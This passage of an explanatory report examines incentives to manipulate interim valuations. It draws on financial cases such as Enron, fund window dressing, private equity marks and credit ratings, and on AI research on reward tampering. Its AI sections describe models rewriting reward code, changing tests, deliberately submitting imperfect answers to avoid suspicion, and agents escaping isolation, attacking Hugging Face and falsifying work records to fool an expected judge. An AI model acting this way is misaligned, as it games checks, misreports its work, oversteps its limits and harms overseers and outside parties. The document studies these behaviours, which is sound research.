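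DRW's bids led to a court case about this problem. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of such contracts, argued that bidding to influence the daily price was manipulation even if the bids had another purpose. According to the law firm Skadden (2018), DRW presented evidence that its bids were below its own estimate of fair value and might have attracted trading partners. The judge rejected the regulator's claim. Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard* explains that the trading had moved the price in DRW's favour, but that the court found no evidence of an "artificial" price, which the law required to prove manipulation.

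If DRW's estimate was right, its bids moved the mark closer to the truth and also increased the firm's income. A test of intent and a test of accuracy can therefore give different results for the same bid. A principal can learn more from a series of acts than from one, for example by checking whether an agent reports failures as promptly as successes. But even a clear pattern may not be conclusive. DRW's bids clustered in the period that set the price, which suggests that the firm cared about the mark but does not show whether the mark was wrong.

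### Incentives to control a variable

Intent is hard to observe, but one can often infer an agent's incentives from how its task and reward are set up. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with *causal influence diagrams*, where squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its reward, and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow from one circle to another means the first quantity can affect the second, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

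An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X when influencing X is a means of changing its reward. To test for this, start with the agent's best policy and change only X, giving it the value it would have had under some other decision d. Then let the effects of that change play out while everything else stays the same. The incentive exists if, for every best policy, the expected reward changes:

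E[U with X set as under d] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward and both averages take into account what the agent knew when it decided.

Suppose that later marks in the four-quarter project don't depend on the mark after the second quarter. If the principal rewards the level of each mark, the agent does best by inflating every mark, which earns 255. Returning only the second-quarter mark to its honest value lowers the total to 235, so the agent has an incentive to control that mark. If the principal instead rewards changes in the marks through settlement, the total is 10 whatever the second-quarter mark is, so the agent has no incentive to control it.

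Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the reward. Both payment schemes have this path, because the agent can influence the mark and the payments depend on the mark, but the path alone doesn't prove that the incentive exists. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what affects what.

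This idea is narrower than *value of control*, which a variable has if the agent would benefit from setting it, even if the agent can't. A project agent might benefit from a general boom that lifts every valuation, but it can't cause one. An agent can also affect a variable without having an incentive to control it. For example, an agent rewarded only for the final outcome may raise the share price through good work, although the price has no effect on its reward.

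*Agent Incentives* describes a similar problem in a recommender system. The system chooses posts, which influence a user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. A more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system can get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The user's opinions play the same role here as the valuers' opinions in a project. The paper proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then gains no reward by changing those opinions, provided the predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts.

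### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies these diagrams to an agent's influence on its own reward process. In *reward-function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, or the rule's output. This includes *feedback tampering*, in which the agent influences the human feedback that trains or updates the rule. In *reward-input tampering*, the agent leaves the rule alone and gives it false information.

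In one example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, but the designer wants only diamonds. Two squares hold the reward settings for rocks and for diamonds, each either +1 or −1, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its square. An agent that simply maximises reward will set both to +1, which is reward-function tampering, and collect rocks as well as diamonds. In another version, the agent can stick fake pictures of diamonds to its own camera. This is reward-input tampering, because the rule still rewards diamonds but now counts the fakes.

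The fake pictures deprive the agent of useful information, because it sees through the same camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function observe the world separately. This is normally the case with outside valuers, since an agent can send them a false report and keep an accurate one for itself.

An agent can get an undeserved reward without tampering with the reward process. If the designer's rule gives a high reward to a useless state, the agent can go to that state. Everitt and colleagues call this *gaming* a badly specified reward. The difference between gaming and tampering depends on what the designer intended, so the agent's actions alone don't show which one occurred.

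The table matches each channel with its nearest category, treating the valuer as if it were the reward function.

| Channel | What the agent needs | Honest activity it can resemble | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the asset | A market and money | Investing | None fits well |
| Changing the evidence | Communication, or access to a sensor | Disclosure, persuasion | Reward-input tampering |
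| Choosing, pressing or colluding with the valuer | Communication, money, or a say in who the valuer is | Hiring an expert, disputing an error | Reward-function tampering (feedback tampering if the ratings train a reward model) |
| Choosing what is marked and when | Control over submissions | Setting priorities | Reward-input tampering or gaming |
| Interfering with the computation or record | Access to the system | Correcting a mistake | Reward-function tampering |
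| Steering the world towards the forecast | Influence over the event | Meeting a target | Gaming |

The match is poor for trading and for pressure on valuers, because both involve other agents with their own interests. Other traders can profit by selling to someone who pays too much, and a journalist under pressure can publish the threats, as Fabian did. The settings in the grid can't respond in these ways. Calling a trade a false input to the market's pricing rule would also make every investor who moved a price a tamperer.

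Several of the safeguards proposed by Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A published mark differs because it can also bring a project money, so an agent might inflate it even if its own reward no longer depended on the mark.

### Language models and their own scores

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), an early demonstration, trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In a small share of trials, the model went on to rewrite its own reward function. The experimenters had built the series for this purpose, so the result showed only that such behaviour could spread from one kind of task to another.

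A year later, the behaviour was appearing in ordinary evaluations. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the newest models from several developers tried to raise their scores by changing tests or scoring code, and often succeeded. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had designed the tasks to resist cheating and tried them out on people.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gave models an easier way to earn undeserved reward by letting a model's grade for its own work determine its reward. Inflating the grade earned more reward than honest effort. The experiments covered only two fairly small models and three tasks, but they tested the extreme case of an agent choosing its own valuer. The paper also suggests that more capable models might inflate grades that don't affect their immediate reward, because grades can influence whether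 people trust and deploy them. That would be the closest parallel to an agent inflating its valuation to attract resources.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of grid tasks into text and found that leading models, with no special training, often earned high visible reward while failing a hidden safety objective. Reinforcement learning did not fix this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before they had tried the safe one. A principal that waits for an agent to discover honest work by trial and error could face the same problem.

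In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model acts as it does *because* of what it thinks its valuer wants, which none of the results above shows. A model that follows its developers' wishes and one that only seeks a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

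A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, so these rates don't estimate how a released product would behave. But they are good evidence that a belief about the valuer can drive behaviour, and that this influence can grow during training.

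Across 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues also compared pairs of authorities that didn't include a grader. The models' tendency to side with one over the other changed little during training, while their deference to graders grew. A model might therefore defer more to an outside rater or market only if it sees that rater or market as the source of its reward. Rewarding the model based on interim valuations would encourage it to see them that way.

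Models may also aim for a score that looks plausible. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. An agent that cares about its future valuations might avoid extreme ones for the same reason.

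The largest known incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, but investigators from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The Decoder also noted that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all major AI companies.

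Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a general way to produce the required answers. They believed this wasn't enough, because they expected an AI judge to read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never set up such a judge, but the agents put much of their joint effort into influencing what it would see. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in altering those records, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but because they searched the material largely with AI tools, the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

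In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reasons for altering records always concerned the automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident is therefore most relevant to marks from an AI judge that relies on the agent's own account of its work. Traders or human raters with other sources of information would be harder to fool this way, and none of these studies tested whether a model would spend months trying.

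## What have managers and funds done when judged on interim valuations?

Managers and investment funds have worked under interim valuations for decades, often over periods of months or years that tests of AI agents don't cover. In a few cases, prosecutors have obtained confessions of manipulation. Most of the other evidence is statistical and shows that valuations tend to be high when managers have the most to gain from them. Manipulation, honest optimism or good timing can each produce that pattern.

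### Enron's video contract

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its earnings for years. It had adopted mark-to-market accounting for its gas contracts in the early 1990s, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. This allowed Enron to report all the revenue from a ten-year, $100 million contract in the quarter it was signed, as Moss explains in *The unmaking of Enron Broadband*. Gas traders could supply prices for some of these contracts, but in newer businesses with no market, Enron valued its own work using its own projections.

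Broadband was one of the newer businesses. In January 2000 Enron presented its internet network to stock analysts, and its share price rose from $54 to $67 in a day. It also announced that the broadband unit would lose $60 million that year. In April the unit signed an agreement with Blockbuster, the largest American video rental chain, to send films to people's homes over the network. An internal Enron document described this as a 20-year contract with an eventual value of $900 million. But Enron did not yet have the technology, and Blockbuster lacked the rights to distribute new films online, which it warned could take years to get.

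By late summer the unit was heading for a loss much larger than $60 million, and its finance chief, Kevin Howard, looked for a way to record some of the contract's future income in 2000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later sued Howard and a colleague. Under the plan described in the SEC's *Complaint*, the unit would estimate its revenue over the life of the contract and move the contract into a joint venture. It would then sell an investor part of the venture for the discounted present value of some of the expected income, and record the proceeds as earnings at once.

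This was technically a sale, not a revaluation of something Enron still held, but the price worked like an interim valuation because it came from 20-year projections and Enron went on running the project. Regulators alleged a simpler case in the same quarter, in which Enron's managers needed another $100 million of earnings and told staff to add about that much to the recorded value of an oil and gas company Enron owned.

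An outside buyer can be a good valuer because it loses money if it pays too much. Enron removed that risk for its buyer, an investment vehicle that the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) had set up and funded. For Enron to count the deal as a sale, at least 3% of the vehicle's funding had to be money that an investor could lose. CIBC put up the 3%, but the SEC's *Complaint* against the bank alleges that Enron had orally promised to repay it. Bank staff called this "trust me" equity. Howard made a similar promise to nCube, a small technology company that served as the joint-venture partner, that it would get its money back within months, plus a fixed profit.

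Enron recorded $53 million from the deal in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. The first sum let the unit report that it had met its target. Without it, the year's loss would have been about $113 million instead of $60 million. The service never got beyond a trial in four places with roughly a thousand users, and Moss reports that only a handful of them paid. Blockbuster never entered the trial in its own accounts because it thought the trial was too small, according to Sound & Vision's *Blockbuster Baffled by Enron Claims*.

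The unit also accepted large potential costs to protect the mark. Blockbuster could end the contract because Enron had failed to sign up four regional telephone companies by December 2000. In exchange for taking on those costs, the unit got an extension to March, which kept the contract in force while the sale went through. The day before the sale closed, a lawyer who had worked on the extension wrote that the contract would probably have to end within two months anyway.

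The two companies ended their agreement on March 9, 2001, but Enron still recorded the second payment of $58 million for that quarter. Kenneth Rice, then the unit's chief executive, later testified that he had likened the second deal to another dose of crack cocaine (Seid, 2006, *'One more hit of crack cocaine'*). According to the Mail & Guardian, Rice disliked using such deals to meet earnings targets but felt he had no choice.

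In October 2001 Enron (2001) announced $1.01 billion of one-off losses after tax. Restructuring the broadband unit accounted for $180 million of this, including severance pay, losses on inventory and a lower value for the business that supplied films and other content. Enron gave no separate figure for Blockbuster, so we can't tell from the announcement how much of the $111 million it was reversing.

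Before that, Enron had worked to avoid settlement. Between 1998 and 2001 it made about 34 deals with CIBC that the SEC describes as loans disguised as sales. If the bank had sold an asset to someone else for less than Enron's recorded price, Enron would have had to report a loss. Both sides therefore expected Enron to buy the assets back, and Enron repaid the bank's equity in full even when an asset had lost value. The equivalent in the four-quarter project would be an agent that pays to postpone the final measurement so that the principal never deducts the extra 20.

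Executives could also collect their own rewards early. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that five executives from the broadband unit made about $155 million by selling Enron shares at inflated prices. According to the SEC, some of them helped inflate the price by changing the evidence that analysts saw. Early drafts of the January 2000 presentation included statements that the network's software was still under development, but all of these were missing from later drafts. A higher share price also gave Enron itself more to spend, because the company had tied a credit line to its share price, as Stan Hanks, the unit's former technology chief, told Moss. Enron could use some of that money to push the price up again.

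Enron is an unusually clear case because the evidence includes a confession. In 2009 Howard pleaded guilty to falsifying Enron's records, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Kevin Howard*. He admitted that he had not told the auditors about nCube's plan to leave, although he knew it would probably have led them to reject the accounting. The confession establishes that he hid the terms of the sale, but not that the projections behind the price were insincere. Former employees told Moss that they had believed in the technology.

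At an earlier stage of the case, in 2006, a jury convicted Howard, partly on the theory that he had deprived Enron of his "honest services". The trial judge then threw out the convictions, and Davis (2008), in *United States of America v. Kevin Howard*, upheld that decision. In a similar Enron case, the appeals court had ruled that employees do not deprive their employer of honest services when they pursue a goal the employer set and believe that both sides benefit. Enron wanted its staff to meet the earnings target, and the manipulation hurt shareholders and lenders, who were relying on the earnings figures.

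### Cutting useful spending to meet a target

A manager can also raise reported earnings without falsifying anything. Accounting rules generally count research and advertising as costs in the period when the company pays for them. If a company spends $10 million less on research this quarter, its pre-tax profit for the quarter rises by $10 million, while any sales lost because it invented fewer products will be missing from its accounts years later. The reported profit is accurate, so an auditor has nothing to correct. Stock market investors, who set the valuation here, see the higher profit more easily than the lost research.

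Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 American financial executives on what they would do if their company was about to miss an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. Far fewer said they would change an accounting assumption. In answer to a related question, 78% said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

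The executives described a deliberate sacrifice, so optimism doesn't easily explain their answers. But the questions were hypothetical, and the answers don't show how often executives make such cuts or how much the cuts cost. The survey also took place soon after the Enron scandal, when executives had good reason to avoid accounting tricks and even more reason not to admit to them.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) studies what executives do by using the dates when their shares vest. Companies often pay a chief executive partly in shares that can't be sold until they vest, several years later. Executives tend to sell around this time, so they care more than usual about that quarter's share price.

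Simply comparing executives with short-term and long-term pay would be misleading, because a company with few good investments might choose short-term pay. Using vesting dates reduces this problem. A board that granted shares in 2008 to vest in the spring of 2012 was probably not reacting to the investment opportunities of spring 2012. The method would still fail if boards timed vesting to match the planned end of a big project, since the end of the project would then explain the fall in investment.

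Edmans and colleagues found that investment grew more slowly in quarters when more shares vested. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting shares, which is a fairly typical difference, went with an annualised fall in the growth of research and capital spending of 0.2% of the company's total assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. For a company with $10 billion of assets, the fall is about $20 million. In the same quarters, companies issued more positive earnings guidance and analysts raised their forecasts, so executives may have been influencing the information valuers received as well as cutting costs.

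A fall in investment could still be good for shareholders if the company had been wasting money. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) notes that this makes it difficult to show that the fall destroys long-term value, so it examines share buybacks and takeovers, whose long-run returns researchers can measure. Both were more common when more of the chief executive's shares were vesting. Returns over the following years were also worse when these deals coincided with more vesting, which one would not expect if executives were simply buying undervalued companies.

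The survey and the vesting studies are good evidence that concern for the current share price changes real decisions, though the average reduction in investment is modest. Investors may expect such cuts and allow for them when they value the company, as in a model by the economist Jeremy Stein, but the research would still be cancelled.

### Buying shares on the last day of the quarter

Investment funds usually report their performance at the end of each quarter, using the closing prices of the shares they hold. The market sets these prices, but a fund can raise them by buying more of the same shares shortly before the close.

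Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002), in *Leaning for the Tape*, found signs that American mutual funds bought shares to inflate their year-end valuations. About 80% of the funds beat the S&P 500 index of large companies on the last trading day of the year, but only 37% did so on the first trading day of the next year. They estimated the inflation at about 0.5% a year for funds that held large companies and well over 2% for funds that held small ones. Small companies' shares trade less, so a given purchase moves their price further.

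Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?*, ranked shares by the percentage of each company owned by hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy and institutional investors. Prices of the top 25% rose by 0.30% more than expected on the last day of the quarter and lost 0.25% the next day. A large part of the rise came in the last minutes of trading.

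The quick reversal suggests that the price hadn't risen on good news about the companies. But funds might buy at the end of a quarter for innocent reasons, such as investing new money or showing popular shares in their reports, and these purchases could also push prices up for a day. The stronger evidence is that both studies found larger effects where funds had more to gain. In the hedge fund study, these were funds with the strongest incentive to improve their rank against competitors. In the mutual fund study, the pattern of inflation matched the rewards that funds could expect from new investors. Neither study could observe what a manager intended, but innocent buying could explain these results only if it followed the same pattern of incentives.

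Inflating a fund's December value raises that year's return but lowers the next year's, so the effect cancels over two years, as it does when a principal pays for changes in valuation up to and including settlement. The fund can still gain because investors compare annual results. A high rank in December attracts new investors, not all of whom leave when the price falls back in January, and the fund earns fees on all the money it manages.

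Hedge funds also charge a share of each year's profits. Many can't charge it again until the fund passes its previous peak value, so a fund that inflates its December value and later recovers has mainly collected the fee early. A fund that closes before it recovers keeps the extra fee.

### Private equity valuations during fundraising

Private equity funds buy companies that have no share price, try to improve them, and sell them several years later. Until then, the fund's managers estimate what each company is worth. They are therefore judged on their own estimates, although auditors and investors may check them. A sale replaces the estimate with an actual price, but managers usually ask investors for money for their next fund long before they have sold everything in the current one.

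This gives managers a reason to overstate their valuations. In *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?*, Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) tested whether managers do so, using a large set of buyout funds, which take over established companies, and venture capital funds, which invest in young ones. According to the trade publication Chief Investment Officer, the data included the payments and valuations of funds held by more than 200 investors and the dates when managers started new funds. The researchers could then compare valuations during fundraising with those at other times.

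Brown and colleagues found that some underperforming managers inflated their reported returns while they were raising money. These managers were less likely to raise another fund, which Brown and colleagues take as a sign that investors see through much of the manipulation. By contrast, the best-performing funds seemed to understate their valuations. A successful manager has less need of a high valuation, and might prefer to impress investors by selling a company for more than its last valuation.

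According to NBER's research summary *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, good current performance helps a manager raise a new fund, while aggressive valuations are associated with a lower chance of raising one. This is evidence that inflating valuations doesn't help on average, but it doesn't prove that any particular manager made a mistake by doing it. Suppose a weak manager has a 10% chance of raising another fund with honest valuations and a 15% chance with inflated ones. Weak managers who inflate would still fail more often than strong managers who report honestly, even though inflating improved their chances by half. To rule this out, researchers would have to know how the same managers would have done with honest valuations. Controlling for current performance helps, but investors may know about weaknesses that the performance figures don't show.

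Brian Baik's work gives some support to this possibility. Managers often value a company by multiplying its annual earnings by a number, called a multiple, based on the prices of similar companies. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year and has $100 million of debt. With a multiple of 8, it is worth $160 million, leaving the fund $60 million after the debt. With a multiple of 10, it is worth $200 million, leaving the fund $100 million. Raising the multiple by a quarter raises the value of the fund's stake by two thirds. The manager can do this by choosing different companies for the comparison, without altering any fact about the business.

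In Institutional Investor's *Here's More Evidence That Private Equity Managers Inflate Fund Values*, Baik says that managers with weak reputations may be able to compete with better-known rivals by raising their valuation multiples. Baik says these managers are "almost forced" to manipulate because they otherwise have so little chance of raising another fund. Evidence about multiples bears more directly on whether managers inflate valuations than evidence about a fund's total return does. An optimistic manager would also choose a high multiple, but optimism alone doesn't explain why the multiple would rise just when the manager is raising money.

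Barber and Yasuda (2017), in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, found that managers tend to raise money when the interim performance of their current fund is at a peak. Performance then declined, especially among less established managers who had sold few companies and so had little to show investors except their own valuations. This is consistent with managers manipulating valuations, but it could also happen if every valuation was honest and managers waited for a good moment to raise money, because results after a peak will on average look worse.

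A study of individual deals, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (2019), gives a third explanation. It found that funds reach a peak because their strong early investments gain value well before fundraising, while weaker later investments lose value mostly after it. It found no evidence of inflated valuations for individual deals.

A fund's reported gain can peak during fundraising even when its marks are accurate. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into early deals that grow to $80 million. Just before raising money, it puts another $50 million into new deals, which it values at cost. It has invested $100 million and holds assets worth $130 million, so it can advertise a 30% gain. Two years later the early deals are still worth $80 million, but the new ones have fallen to $35 million, and the gain is 15%. Anyone looking only at the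 fund's total might suspect that it had inflated its marks to raise money.

The later deals may be weak because managers feel pressure to invest their remaining money before they ask for more. If so, the prospect of fundraising still harms investors by making managers buy companies in a hurry. Stricter valuation rules would not prevent this, and might even give investors false comfort, since the valuations would pass every check.

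The studies disagree less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues found inflation only among some weak managers, and Baik's argument also concerns managers with poor reputations. Such a small group could be hard to detect in a sample of deals where most managers are honest. The deal-level study does show that a peak followed by a decline is, by itself, poor evidence of manipulation. The evidence is stronger when it includes the assumptions behind a valuation and shows that the managers with the most to gain are the ones changing them.

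### Private credit

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, and their loans rarely trade. As in private equity, the fund's manager usually values the assets, sometimes with help from a valuation firm it hires. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, published a review of how firms value private assets, including loans. It found that firms had often recognised the conflict between setting valuations and earning fees based on them. They were less thorough about other conflicts, including the use of current valuations to market new funds. Many also lacked clear rules for when an unexpected event should lead them to revalue an asset before the next scheduled date.

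Without such rules, a manager can leave an old valuation in place. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that BlackRock had cut its valuation of a loan to Renovo Home Partners, a home improvement company, to zero, about a month after valuing it at 100 cents on the dollar. The earlier valuation was a poor guide to the outcome, but the size of the fall doesn't show why. The lender may have deliberately delayed the cut, it may have hoped for a rescue that failed, or the company's position may have worsened quickly. To tell which, one would need to know what the lender had learned about the company and when.

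The regulator's review has a similar limit. It examined whether firms had procedures to control conflicts of interest but did not estimate how much those conflicts had raised valuations.

### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. It serves as an interim valuation until the debt is repaid or the borrower defaults. In the main American system, the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it, so the issuer can influence the rating by choosing which agency to hire.

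Letting issuers choose among rating agencies can raise ratings in two ways. In *rating shopping*, an issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary view and publishes only the most favourable one. The published rating tends to be too high even if every agency is honest, just as an agent with two noisy draft valuations gains by submitting the higher one. In *rating catering*, an agency relaxes its standards to win or keep the business.

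Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

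Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in bond quality can't explain the result, and ratings shopping can't easily explain it either. S&P raised its ratings mainly where it could expect larger fees or where the bond was lower quality, which suggests that the payments affected its judgement. The comparison doesn't show which of the two levels was more accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974.

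Later evidence comes from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many debts and divide the payments into slices of differing risk. A bank that created a CDO wanted as much of it as possible to receive the top rating, AAA. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading rating agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported. The adjustments were larger for CDOs where the model supported a smaller AAA slice, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

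The downgrades suggest that the upward adjustments did not usually reflect real information that the model lacked. If they had, the adjusted CDOs should not have done worse. The agency's staff may still have believed in their adjustments, since commercial pressure can make people optimistic without their deciding to mislead anyone.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested whether issuers shopped for the most favourable rating or agencies catered to issuers by loosening their ratings to win business. If issuers were mainly shopping, slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than slices with only one AAA rating, because a single rating might mean that the other agency had been less favourable. Instead, the slices with two ratings defaulted more often. The agencies also made larger upward adjustments when their competitor's assumptions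 were more lenient. Both findings fit catering better than pure shopping. They also suggest that a second valuer gives little protection when both valuers compete for the approval of the party they are valuing.

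## Does the incentive vanish when the valuers expect manipulation?

Valuers who expect an agent to inflate its reports can correct for it, as private equity investors seem to do with inflated fund valuations, but the agent may still have an incentive to inflate. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers will inflate earnings at a real cost to the company even when investors correct for the inflation exactly. This contradicts the economist Michael Jensen's 1986 argument that managers who care about the share price have no reason to sacrifice the long term if inflated earnings can't systematically fool investors.

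### Stein's model

In the model, a company's *natural* earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, not even the manager. The manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by cutting customer service or by charging prices that drive customers away later. Reported earnings in year t are

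eₜ = natural earningsₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁),

where bₜ is this year's borrowing and c(bₜ₋₁) is what last year's borrowing costs now. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r next year, where r is the discount rate, so it is like a loan at a fair rate. Each further dollar costs more because the manager has to give up better investments. The company is therefore worth most when the manager borrows nothing.

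Investors see the earnings but not the borrowing. Each year the company pays out its earnings, and the share price then equals the expected discounted value of all later earnings. The manager sells a fraction π of their shares at that price and keeps the rest. A high π can represent other reasons for the manager to care about the current share price, such as the threat of a takeover or a plan to issue new shares.

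Investors expect the manager to borrow the same amount every year, so they correct each year's earnings for it. They then forecast future earnings from a weighted average of the corrected figures. The latest year has weight α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2, where k is the variance of the yearly changes in the lasting part of earnings divided by the variance of the luck. The weight is close to zero when earnings are mostly luck, and higher when the company's prospects change quickly.

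Suppose the manager now secretly borrows one dollar more than investors expect. Investors mistake it for natural earnings and raise their forecast for every later year by α₀, which raises the share price by α₀/r. The manager gains 1 from the higher payout and πα₀/r from the shares they sell. On the shares they keep, they lose c′(b) next year, where c′(b) is the cost of the last dollar borrowed. The manager stops when the gain equals the discounted loss:

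c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r].

In equilibrium, investors expect the manager to borrow the amount that solves this equation. If π = 0, the right-hand side is 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. If r is 10%, α₀ is 0.5 and the manager sells only 2% of their shares, the right-hand side is about 1.23. The manager then gives up any investment that returns less than 23%, including those that return more than 10% and are worth making.

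Economists call this *signal jamming*, which means distorting a signal that observers already expect to be distorted and correct for. Investors subtract the usual amount whatever the manager does, so a manager who doesn't borrow looks like one who borrowed as usual and had a bad year. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off with no borrowing and no suspicion, but if investors stopped correcting, managers could fool them by borrowing.

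### A simplified example

The following simplification keeps only the main trade-off. An agent adds b to its report, which later lowers the outcome by b²/20. The valuers raise the mark by 0.6 for each extra unit the agent reports. The agent cares equally about the mark and the outcome, so inflating by b changes its payoff by

0.5 × 0.6b − 0.5 × b²/20 = 0.3b − 0.025b²,

which is largest at b = 6. The valuers can do the same calculation. They subtract 6 from the report and take another 36/20 = 1.8 off the mark for the damage they expect. The table shows the results for a project that would be worth 50 without manipulation.

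| Inflation the valuers expect | Actual inflation | Mark | Outcome | Agent's payoff (average of mark and outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 6 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 50.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 44.6 | 50 | 47.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 48.2 |

The agent gains 0.9 by inflating, whether or not the valuers expect it. When they expect it, the mark is accurate, but the project still loses 1.8 of its value. The agent would also prefer the outcome in the first row, but it can't get that outcome unless it convinces the valuers that it won't inflate.

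The project's loss grows quickly as the agent puts more weight on the interim mark. If the weights are 20% on the mark and 80% on the outcome, the agent inflates by 1.5 and the project loses about 0.1. With 80% on the mark and 20% on the outcome, the agent inflates by 24 and the project loses 28.8. If the principal pays for changes in the mark up to and including settlement, with the right discounting, the interim mark has no net weight and the agent has no reason to inflate.

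The incentive also depends on how much the valuers rely on the report. Signal jamming goes back to a model by Bengt Holmström in which an employee works harder to look talented. According to the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the employee works less hard when performance is a noisier sign of talent, and harder when the employer is less certain how talented the employee is. An employer may welcome this extra effort, so signal jamming does harm only when the hidden action is harmful, as in Stein's model.

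Stein expects less signal jamming at young technology companies, because their current earnings say little about a product they haven't developed yet. He also describes the chipmaker Analog Devices, which set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in such companies. The companies' losses didn't appear in Analog's reported earnings until accounting standards changed in 1985. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984 but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. The timing fits the model, but this is one company, and Analog reported the new expenses separately, which should have helped investors allow for them.

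Signal jamming is hard to detect from share prices. Prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and Stein's model predicts this rise even though its managers cut investment to please the market. If managers reject every project that returns less than 23%, investors who learn that they have accepted one can infer that it returns at least that much. The rise is therefore not good evidence for Jensen's view that managers have no reason to cut investment to please the market.

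### When valuers don't know what the agent wants

Stein's investors can subtract the right amount because they know how much the manager cares about the share price. In a model by Fischer and Verrecchia (2000), which Smith derives in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, investors don't know this. The manager inflates the report by b to maximise

xP − cb²/2,

where P is the share price, c sets the manager's personal cost of inflating, and x is how much the manager gains from a higher price. Only the manager knows x. If the price rises by β for each unit reported, the manager chooses b = βx/c. Investors know the average of x, so they can subtract the average inflation, but the variation in x stays in the report as extra noise. They allow for this noise by giving the report less weight:

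β = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₙ² + β²σₓ²/c²).

Here σᵥ² is the variance of the company's value, σₙ² the variance of the ordinary noise in its earnings, and σₓ² the variance of x.

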